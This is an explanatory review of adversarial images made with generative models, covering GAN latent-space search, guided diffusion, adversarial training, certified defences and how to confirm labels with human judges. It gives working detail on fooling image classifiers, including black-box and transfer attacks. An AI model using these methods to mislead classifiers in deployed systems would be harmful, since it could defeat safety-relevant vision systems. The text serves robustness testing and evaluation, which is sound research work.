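# Adversarial images made with generative models: latent-space search, guided diffusion and how to judge the results

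## What generated adversarial images are and what they test

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input built to make the classifier return the wrong label. The classic method is to change the pixels of a correctly classified photograph so slightly that people hardly notice. Since about 2018, researchers have also used generative models, programs that synthesise new images, to make pictures that people label easily but the classifier gets wrong, without starting from a photograph.

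Generated images can expose errors that small pixel changes to test images cannot. A classifier may score 99% on its test set, remain accurate when an attacker slightly changes the pixels of those images, and still misclassify an ordinary-looking digit whose pixels differ greatly from those of every test image.

### Small changes and how to measure them

A computer stores an image as a list of $n$ numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. The classifiers they study end in a step called softmax, which gives every class a non-negative score so that the scores add up to 1. The predicted label $f(x)$ of an image $x$ is the class with the highest score.

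In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the change to an image that most increased a network's error. They found barely perceptible changes that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on a different part of the data, to misclassify the image.

"Hardly perceptible" is awkward to compute, so researchers usually put a distance in its place. For a difference $v = x - x'$ between two images, the general formula is

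$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Most work uses either the Euclidean norm, with $p = 2$, or the max-norm, which is the limit as $p$ grows:

$$\|x - x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)^2}, \qquad \|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

An attacker must then keep the distance below a budget $\epsilon$. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, a common budget for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, gives a distance of only 0.03 in the max-norm but about 1.7 in the Euclidean norm. Carlini and Wagner use both and concede that no distance measures human perception perfectly.

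### Two definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down what happens when the budget goes. They let $o(x)$ stand for the label that people give an image (the "oracle") and $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of images that people can label at all. Given a set of test images $\mathcal{T}$, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

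$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, somewhere within $\epsilon$ of $x$ lies a test image that the classifier gets right, people see the same thing in both, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

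The definition of $\mathcal{A}_p$ requires $o(x) \ne f(x)$, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. $\mathcal{A}_u$ can also contain misclassified images that are not near any test image. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to perturbations puts stickers on an existing sign, while one without that limit can make a new sign, perhaps smaller and in another typeface, that drivers still read as a stop sign.

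In the perturbation setting, the tester makes a small change to a labelled test image $x'$ and assumes that the label still applies to the result, $x$, so there is no need to ask people what they see in it. An image generated without an $x'$ has no label to inherit, so its true label is unknown. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a contest on such images, points out that human judges have to look at every one.

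Keeping a perturbation within a norm bound does not guarantee that people will still see the same thing in the image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, so that people would see a different digit. They counted a change as successful when more than 70% of their labellers agreed on the new digit. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, an automated procedure succeeded on 21% of images and editing by hand succeeded on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

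Those budgets are large, and the changes were aimed at the human label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report an estimate that is more worrying for ordinary practice in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. Although AutoAttack targets only the classifier, a small human study suggested that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images.

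A better distance measure would not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had such a distance could label any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. So inherited labels are a decent approximation when the budget is small, but a tester who works without a budget can't rely on them.

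### How the generators work

Early work on generated adversarial images used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN has two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$ in a single pass. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training pits them against each other:

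$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $x$ is a real image. Training teaches the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to make them harder to tell apart. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, with unlimited capacity, the game is at its optimum when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half everywhere. After training, one keeps only the generator. The latent space is the set of all latent vectors. Song and colleagues search it for a $z$ whose image the classifier gets wrong.

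Controlling what the image depicts requires giving the generator a class label $y$ as a second input, written $g(z, y)$. Song and colleagues use a variant called AC-GAN, which trains an additional classifier alongside the discriminator and rewards the generator when that classifier assigns the generated image to class $y$.

Diffusion models, now the more common choice, start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. In the version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training begins by destroying images. At step $t$ the process mixes in a little Gaussian noise, with a variance $\beta_t$ that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Writing $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, one can jump straight to any stage:

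$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. By the last step the factor in front of $x_0$ has fallen to about 0.006, so practically nothing of the image is left. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Sampling then runs backwards from random noise $x_T$, subtracting a share of the predicted noise at each step and adding back a little fresh noise $\eta$ (none at the very last step):

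$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\, \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t \eta.$$

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways of controlling what a diffusion model generates. Classifier-free guidance combines two noise predictions, one made with the class label and one without, as $\omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) + (1-\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. At $\omega = 1$ this is the prediction for class $y$, and larger values push the image harder towards that class. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, so that each step moves the image towards a higher score for $y$. Adversarial guidance also adds a classifier's gradient, but it takes the gradient from the classifier under attack, or from a stand-in, and uses it to favour a wrong label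 while the diffusion model continues to generate the intended class.

Song and colleagues note that if a generator could produce every image that people would label, and always drew the class it was given, one could in principle list all the unrestricted adversarial examples of a classifier by finding every $z$ and $y$ with $f(g(z,y)) \ne y$. Real generators fall short on both counts. Sometimes they draw something other than the given class, which makes a correct classifier look mistaken. They can also leave out much of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN may map many latent vectors to the same picture. A search can't find errors on images the generator never produces, so finding no errors is only weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

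### What the attacker can see, and what the defender can do

With white-box access, the attacker has the whole target classifier, including its architecture and weights, and can compute gradients through it. Under Brown and colleagues' contest rules, the attacker also gets the training code. With query access, the attacker can submit images and see either the full list of scores or just the top label. With transfer access, the attacker cannot query the target during the search, so they build images against a surrogate classifier whose gradients are available and hope that the target makes the same mistakes.

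*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats transfer as one of the attacks that work without gradients from the target. How much weaker such attacks are than white-box ones depends on their access to the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack that uses the target's scores during diffusion sampling, and it beat the strongest transfer attacks in both success and image quality.

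On the defending side, adversarial training teaches the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) trains a network by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the largest loss $L$, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. For the inner search, the paper uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps up the gradient of the loss and pulls the image back inside the allowed set $S$ whenever it leaves. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack it was tested on. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% under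 AutoAttack.

A certified defence proves, for particular images, that no change within a stated distance alters the model's prediction. It does not prove that the prediction is still correct after the change. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with certificates for 87% of the MNIST test images at a max-norm distance of 0.4, using digits they had altered within that distance so that the correct label changed. The model agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the automated procedure and 12% of those edited by hand.

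Purification cleans the classifier's input without changing the classifier. The defender passes each image through a generative model, which should rebuild it without the adversarial changes, and then classifies the result. Song and colleagues list PixelDefend and Defense-GAN among the methods that remove perturbations.

All of these defences are designed for small changes to a clean original image. An image synthesised from noise has no clean original, so their guarantees do not cover it. The defences may still work on such an image, and if they fail, the failure does not refute a certificate, because the theorem covers a different set of images. Song and colleagues make this point about their own results.

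### Generated, edited and naturally occurring errors

Researchers define "unrestricted" adversarial images differently. Brown and colleagues include any unambiguous image that the classifier gets wrong, whether the attacker rotated a photograph, altered its pixels or tried pictures until one worked. Other definitions are narrower, and they differ from one another. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), on laser-scanner data, reserves the term for inputs generated from scratch. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies it to existing images that a diffusion model has partly noised, altered in that intermediate state and rebuilt. In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues also study edited photographs, some of them only recoloured, and their formal definition excludes images made from scratch.

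An edited photograph has an original with a known label, so a tester can check whether the edit preserved that label and whether viewers notice the editing. An image generated from scratch has no original, so the tester has to establish its label and judge its realism against real images in general.

The word "natural" has a similar problem. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses it for real, unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 of these photographs in 200 classes. To build it, they downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, removed those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly, and picked clear single-object pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a further cut to vary the types of mistake left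 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. They estimated human accuracy on the finished dataset at about 90%. Networks not used in the selection also misclassified the images. DenseNet-121, for example, scored around 2%, though this 2019 result is little guide to how today's classifiers would perform.

Collins and colleagues, by contrast, generate their images, and call them natural because they are meant to resemble errors of the ImageNet-A kind. Their definition of the constrained set is also looser than Song and colleagues'. It allows a change of zero and does not require the classifier to have labelled the starting photograph correctly, so the set includes every misclassified real photograph. Under Song and colleagues' definition, such a photograph qualifies only if a correctly classified test image with the same human label lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Counts of adversarial examples under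 the looser definition therefore include mistakes the classifier makes without being attacked.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved "fooling images" by random mutation, keeping whichever scored highest for some class. The results were static and abstract patterns that networks labelled as digits or familiar objects, often with 99.99% confidence, but that people could not recognise as such. A fooling image has no human label, so it lies outside $\mathcal{O}$ and cannot be an unrestricted adversarial example. It exposes a different fault, which is that the classifier names an object where there is none. A generator pushed hard to fool a classifier can also produce unrecognisable images, and a tester who counts them as successes is measuring this fault instead of the intended one.

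### The steps of a test

1. Generate the images. Fix the intended class, the generator and the level of access in advance, and keep the failed attempts, because the success rate needs them in its denominator.

2. Confirm the labels. Show each image to several people who do not know the intended class, and let them answer that it shows none of the classes. This catches the unrecognisable pictures and also the flipped-label images, in which the generator really drew what the classifier named.

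3. Judge the realism. A digit can be legible and still look obviously manufactured. Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with one from the dataset and asked people to pick out the synthetic one, a task on which guessing gives 50%.

4. Compare with a baseline. Run the same generator with the attack switched off, and measure the classifier's errors and the viewers' judgements on those images too. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong label needs to change nothing at all in 20% of cases.

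5. Report the attack success rate together with the access level, the number of images and the way people confirmed the labels. If 90 of 100 generated images draw a wrong answer from the classifier but people see the intended class in only 60 of those 90, the attack produced 60 adversarial examples.

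## Searching a GAN's latent space for misclassified images

Searching for a misclassified image pixel by pixel mostly turns up noise, because almost all settings of an MNIST image's 784 pixel values look like static. A GAN trained on digits may need only 64 latent numbers to generate an image, and most vectors drawn from the latent distribution used in training produce something a person can read. So the tester changes the latent vector, generates an image from it and checks the classifier's label, repeating until the label is wrong. The hard part is making sure that the misclassified image still shows the intended class.

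### Sampling outward from an existing image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from an existing image $x$ and look for the nearest latent vector whose image gets a different label. A GAN only runs from vector to image, so they train an extra network, the inverter $I$, to go the other way. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\,[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))].$$

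The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The second draws an image from a random $z$, inverts it and measures how far the recovered vector is from $z$. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Euclidean distance and $\lambda = 1$. The adversarial example is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ subject to } \ f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

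Nobody can solve this exactly for a classifier that only returns labels, so they sample:

1. Compute $z' = I(x)$, record the label $f(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random displacements with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$. Add each one to $z'$, generate the image and classify it.
3. If every image keeps the label $f(x)$, raise $r$ by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the image whose vector lies closest to $z'$ among those with a changed label.

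Reaching a distance of 1.61, the average Zhao and colleagues later report for one of their classifiers, would take this search 161 shells and about 800,000 queries. Their second version starts with one wide range. If it finds a vector that changes the label, it shrinks the outer radius to the distance of the closest one. If it finds none, it moves the inner radius halfway towards the outer one and samples the narrower band. When the two radii nearly meet, it samples thin shells further in until a set number in a row yield no such vector. They found this version about four times as fast as the first, with similar results. Either version can miss a closer vector, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the label.

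The condition $f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$ compares two of the classifier's own predictions and uses no human label. A perfect classifier's prediction would change only when the image's true class changed, so the search would widen until it reached a different digit and return a correctly classified image, which is a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues assume that small displacements preserve the class and acknowledge that large ones sometimes do not. A poor inverter can cause a different false alarm. If $G(z')$ is already a bad copy of $x$, the predicted label may change in the first shell for that reason alone.

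They tested the method on MNIST against a random forest of five decision trees (90.45% accurate) and LeNet, an early convolutional network (98.71%). A random forest has no gradients, so most attacks of the time did not work on it. The changes often looked like changes in handwriting. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. In a pilot study with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question, people thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. The only other question was which of the two images was closer to the original, so the answers do not confirm which digit people saw.

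The second image test shows the labelling problem more clearly. It used a small network trained to tell churches from towers in 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with 71.3% accuracy. To change the network's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower, and these edits might well change a person's answer too.

### A loss for generating from scratch

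Song and colleagues drop the starting photograph. They draw a random vector $z^0$, choose an intended class $y_s$ for the generator and a wrong label $y_t$ for the classifier, and follow the gradient of a loss with respect to $z$. Their generator is the class-conditional AC-GAN, which they trained on all the images in each dataset, test images included, because a real attacker could collect plenty of pictures. The loss has three terms:

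$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$. At a probability of 1% for $y_t$, $\mathcal{L}_0$ is 4.61, and at 90% it is 0.11. When any wrong label will do, the attack uses whichever wrong label currently has the highest probability.

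The second term keeps $z$ near its random starting point. For a latent vector of $m$ numbers,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\}.$$

Each number may move by up to $\epsilon$ for free and pays for any distance beyond that. Take an invented vector of four numbers, with $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start $z^0$ | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
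| Current $z$ | 0.55 | −1.45 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Distance moved | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Excess over 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The excesses sum to 0.25, so $\mathcal{L}_1 = 0.25/4 = 0.0625$. With $\lambda_1 = 50$, this adds 3.125 to the loss. If the move raises the probability of the wrong label from 1% to 90%, $\mathcal{L}_0$ falls by 4.50, so the total still falls. With $\lambda_1 = 100$, the penalty is 6.25, so the same move raises the total. Song and colleagues use 50 or 100 depending on the experiment.

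This bound is meant to keep the images varied. Without it, the search could end at the same image of each class whatever the starting point. Staying near an ordinary latent vector should also help keep the image legible, but the attack doesn't limit the distance between the images themselves.

The third term is meant to protect the intended class:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)),$$

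where $c$ is the auxiliary classifier that the AC-GAN trained alongside its generator. It acts as a stand-in for a human labeller, and that only works if its mistakes differ from the target's. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two are relatively uncorrelated. If $c$ made the same mistakes as $f$, the term would steer the search away from the very images it is looking for.

They did not use this term on MNIST, where $\lambda_2$ is 0, so only the class input and the soft bound kept the digit from changing. On SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifiers sorted into female and male), $\lambda_2$ is 100. They report no comparison with and without the term, so how much it helps is unknown. The free range $\epsilon$ is 0.1 on MNIST, 0.01 on SVHN, and either 0.001 or 0.1 on CelebA, depending on which way the classifier was to be fooled. Anyone reusing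 the method on new data should expect to tune both values.

The attack takes between 100 and 500 gradient steps from each starting vector. If the classifier still doesn't give the target label, the procedure draws a new $z^0$ and starts again, so every image it returns fools the classifier. Song and colleagues define their success rate as the share of returned images in which paid workers saw the intended class, so the rate excludes abandoned starts.

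A second variant adds a little pixel noise to the generated image:

$$g(z, \tau, y) = g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ has one entry per pixel value, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The search adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together, so it can reach images slightly outside what the generator can produce. Song and colleagues argue that small noise preserves the label, which is reasonable for the 0.03 they use on SVHN and CelebA. On MNIST they use 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues could deliberately change the digit people saw within that limit, so the MNIST labels need checking again.

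The noise variant is also related to the older attacks. If we replace the GAN with a lookup table in which $z$ is the index of a test image, hold $z$ fixed, and set $\lambda_2$ to 0, we optimise only the noise on a fixed photograph, which is close to ordinary PGD.

### Why small latent changes add up

It isn't obvious that moving each latent number by 0.1 should be enough to change a classifier's mind. Song and colleagues adapt an explanation first given for pixel attacks. Take a classifier with two classes whose score is nearly linear, $s(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, and which decides by the sign of the score. Shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction its weight favours. The score then changes by

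$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|,$$

which is about $\epsilon n$ if the weights have an average size of about 1. Each shift is tiny, but there are thousands of them and they all push the same way.

Suppose the generator and classifier together are also nearly linear in $z$, so that $s(g(z, y)) \approx w_g^\top z + b_g$. Shifting each of the $m$ latent numbers by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack changes the score by about $\epsilon m$. With 100 latent numbers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the change is about 10, enough to take a starting score of 5 to about −5. The soft bound adds no penalty, because no latent number changes by more than $\epsilon$.

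The linear approximation can hold only near the starting point, because the generator and the classifier are both deep networks. A bigger assumption is that the generator is ideal and produces a legitimate image of class $y$ for every $z$. Under that assumption, any label change is by definition a classifier error. The argument explains why a search finds label changes so easily, but it gives no reason to think that a real generator keeps producing the intended class during the search. A separate argument for imperfect generators belongs in the discussion of how to count successes.

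### Evolving the latent vectors

A genetic algorithm needs no gradients. It keeps a population of latent vectors, scores the image from each one, combines parts of the best vectors into new ones and adds random changes. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, ran such a search on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two scoring rules. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ for the probability of the intended class. The rules are

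$$F_1 = 1 - p_1, \qquad F_2 = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + (1 - p_k).$$

$F_1$ rewards any loss of confidence, while $F_2$ rewards a near tie between the top two labels and a low probability for the intended class. With $F_2$, 35% of the images generated during the search fooled the MNIST classifier and 75% fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 24% and 58% with $F_1$.

These percentages are not comparable with Song's success rates. They are calculated over every image the search produced, 1.5 million for MNIST, and once a population contains one misclassified digit, the search will produce many similar ones. The counts also differ widely between intended classes, with 108,399 misclassified images for class 3 and only 1,698 for class 9. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they describe no labelling study.

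Under $F_2$, an image scores only 1.01 if the classifier gives 99% probability to a wrong label and 1% to the intended class, but 1.5 if it splits the probability evenly between them. So $F_2$ can favour images the classifier is unsure about, and people will be unsure about some of those too. The search also finds confident errors. Of the 358,333 misclassified images generated as aeroplanes, the classifier gave more than 90% probability to the wrong label for 103,491.

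For comparison, they ran a local search that changes one vector at random, restarts when it gets stuck, and uses the same number of evaluations. The genetic algorithm found 523,273 misclassified digits, compared with 410,017 for the local search, and about 2.99 million misclassified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.19 million. The paper gives these gains as 22% and 27% because it divides the difference by the larger count. Dividing by the local search's count, as readers would expect, gives 28% and 36%.

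### Retraining the generator

All of these methods run a new search for each batch of images. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead changes the generator's weights so that any random vector should give an adversarial image directly.

They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN. Then they copy its generator, freeze the original $G_{\text{orig}}$, and train the copy $G_{\text{att}}$ on a weighted sum of two losses. One is low when the target classifier gives the wrong label $y_t$ to the copy's image. The other is the Euclidean distance

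$$\|G_{\text{orig}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z, y)\|_2,$$

where $\rho$ is a little random noise. It keeps each new image close to the one that the original generator would have drawn from the same vector.

The advantage of $G_{\text{att}}$ is its speed once trained. It made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while Wang and colleagues needed at least two and a half minutes with Song's search. The 0.2 seconds excludes training, which has to be repeated for every new target classifier. Against one undefended MNIST network, $G_{\text{att}}$ had a success rate of 98.7%, compared with 82.0% for Song's search and 100% for PGD. Wang and colleagues judged realism by looking at sample images and marking the unrealistic ones. They do not describe having anyone label the images.

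Song's definition of unrestricted adversarial examples already includes the output of AT-GAN. Wang and colleagues call this output "non-constrained" and present it as a wider category, but only by redefining the older term to require a latent vector within $\epsilon$ of another one, a limit that Song's definition doesn't have. The new images are also constrained, because the second loss keeps each one close to a particular generated image in pixel distance. In effect, the copy has learned to apply a perturbation to the original generator's output, and Wang and colleagues note that the objective approaches a perturbation attack as the weight on that loss grows.

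They also try to prove that the adversarial images follow almost the same distribution as real ones when the second loss is small. The proof wrongly infers a small difference between two probability densities from a small distance between two images. Shifting every image by a barely visible amount can move them all to where the original distribution assigns no probability.

### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

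If the search returns the shortest latent distance to a changed label, that distance could serve as a score for the classifier. Zhao and colleagues measured it on 100 test digits. It averaged 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for the more accurate LeNet, and it was larger for LeNet on 78% of the digits. Across 80 digit classifiers with different sizes and training, the distance rose with test accuracy. They suggest using it to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

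Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, use this idea to define a set of robustness measures. One is the average shortest latent distance to a misclassified image, and another is the share of images whose label stays the same under any change within a chosen latent distance. They compute each measure from both random latent vectors and reconstructed photographs. To find the distance, they run PGD on the latent vector to reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

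They compared five small networks on each of three tasks. On faces and on photographs of bedrooms and churches, latent distance rose with accuracy on clean images but not with robustness to pixel changes. In one pair of face classifiers, training on noisy images raised the average pixel distance needed to fool the network from 0.0041 to 0.0143, in units scaled by image size. The latent distance barely changed, from 0.0972 to 0.0957, and accuracy on clean images was nearly the same, at 97.5% and 96.8%. On MNIST, however, latent and pixel robustness rose together.

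A classifier can become more than three times as hard to fool with pixel changes without becoming any harder to fool by searching a generator's latent space. The evidence for this is limited to networks with about 300,000 weights and few classes. PGD can also miss the nearest misclassified image, so any measured distance may be an overestimate.

A flawless classifier's score would be the latent distance at which the generator starts drawing another class. A high score could therefore come from a classifier whose few mistakes are far away in latent space or from one that makes none before the picture changes class, and a reader can't distinguish the two from the score alone. The score also depends on the generator, so two classifiers are comparable only if the tester used the same generator for both.

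### What goes wrong on complex images

The generator was trained to turn random vectors into images, usually vectors whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In 100 dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a length close to $\sqrt{100} = 10$, but an unconstrained search can move far from that length. For example, a vector whose 100 entries all equal 2 has a length of 20, even though 2 is not an unusual value for any single entry. The generator was not trained on vectors like this, so the images it makes from them may be distorted or belong to no class.

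Buzhinsky and colleagues saw this happen. On MNIST, the search needed very large changes, which lengthened the vectors and moved them into a region the generators had not been trained on. On the faces, roughly half of the near-minimal changes at their milder setting left visible artifacts, even though the altered vectors were more probable under the latent distribution than the original vectors.

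The other failure is drift, where the image stays clear but moves from the intended class towards the one the classifier predicts. With an accurate classifier, this is often the easiest way to lower the loss, because the surest way to get a prediction of "cat" is to generate an image of a cat. The class input does not reliably prevent this when the latent vector is unusual.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured both failures. They ran the same genetic search with several kinds of generator, each from 100 starting vectors, and left out the starts that the classifier already got wrong. Two people then looked at each misclassified image and either named a class or rejected the image as invalid, with 364 participants in all. These are the counts for the larger of two step sizes, with a diffusion model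 for comparison:

| Task | GAN: misclassified | GAN: valid | GAN: intended class | Diffusion: misclassified | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 | 67 | 42 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 71 | 23 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 86 | 44 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

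On CIFAR-10, the GAN search changed the classifier's prediction for every usable start, but people confirmed the intended class in only 5 of the 69 images. Most of the others failed the validity check, which required both people to accept the image. On the teddy bears, the main problem was drift. Most of the GAN's images were valid, but 48 of the 71 valid ones no longer showed a teddy bear. Making the steps a tenth of the size did little to help, as people confirmed 4 of 46 images on CIFAR-10 and again 23 of 85 on the teddy bears.

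The comparison between generators is uneven because the CIFAR-10 GAN was a fairly simple network trained from scratch, while the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, pretrained on a huge collection of pictures and then tuned to each task. Stable Diffusion did worse than the GAN on digits. Still, these counts make it hard to accept the 75% that Nesmachnow and Toutouh report for CIFAR-10 as a rate of true errors. Their GAN was different and perhaps much better, but only human labels could show how much better.

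To avoid strange vectors, Maryam and colleagues clamp every latent number to the range seen in training after each change their search makes. Preliminary experiments convinced them that this was essential. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) supports this. It reports that a latent-search tool without such limits often failed to preserve the label on SVHN and produced images that people rejected on ImageNet, and it gives the missing limits as the probable cause. But clamping treats each number separately, so it would still allow the vector of a hundred 2s, and it doesn't prevent drift between classes.

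Pulling the whole vector towards the average is a stronger remedy. Buzhinsky and colleagues shrink each vector before they search around it. Shrinking by 11% left the artifacts described above, and shrinking by 29% gave better pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied the same operation in StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts $z$ into a second latent vector $w$. They replace $w$ with

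$$w' = \bar w + \psi (w - \bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average vector and $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1. They then mix in features of a rival class until the classifier changes its answer. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 images without the shrinking and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 13 and 17, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few images. The price is variety. The average perceptual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on MNIST and from 0.424 to 0.383 on CIFAR-10. A tester who shrinks hard gets cleaner pictures of typical objects and will miss errors on unusual ones.

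### Gradients, sampling or evolution

The choice of search method depends first on the available access to the target model. Gradient-based search needs the target's weights or a surrogate model. Zhao's sampling needs only the target's top label, while both evolutionary searches need its output probabilities.

A gradient search is the obvious first choice when gradients are available. Song's takes a few hundred steps per attempt, while Zhao's original search takes hundreds of thousands of queries. Buzhinsky and colleagues also report that their latent PGD found visibly smaller changes than Zhao's published examples show, though they used different images and a different generator. The usual objection is that a gradient search depends on where it starts and can get stuck. Restarting from new vectors, as Song's and Buzhinsky's teams both do, is a simple way to deal with getting stuck. Nesmachnow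 and Toutouh raise the same objection to argue for evolutionary search, and add that latent spaces lack a clear structure for gradients to follow. However, they compared their method only with a random local search, not with a gradient search.

Sampling suits classifiers without gradients, such as random forests, and testers who want to estimate the nearest error and can run many queries. Evolution needs far fewer queries if the tester will accept any error. In the MNIST test by Maryam and colleagues, the GAN search with larger steps averaged 107 rounds of 25 images, or roughly 2,700 classifier queries per starting vector.

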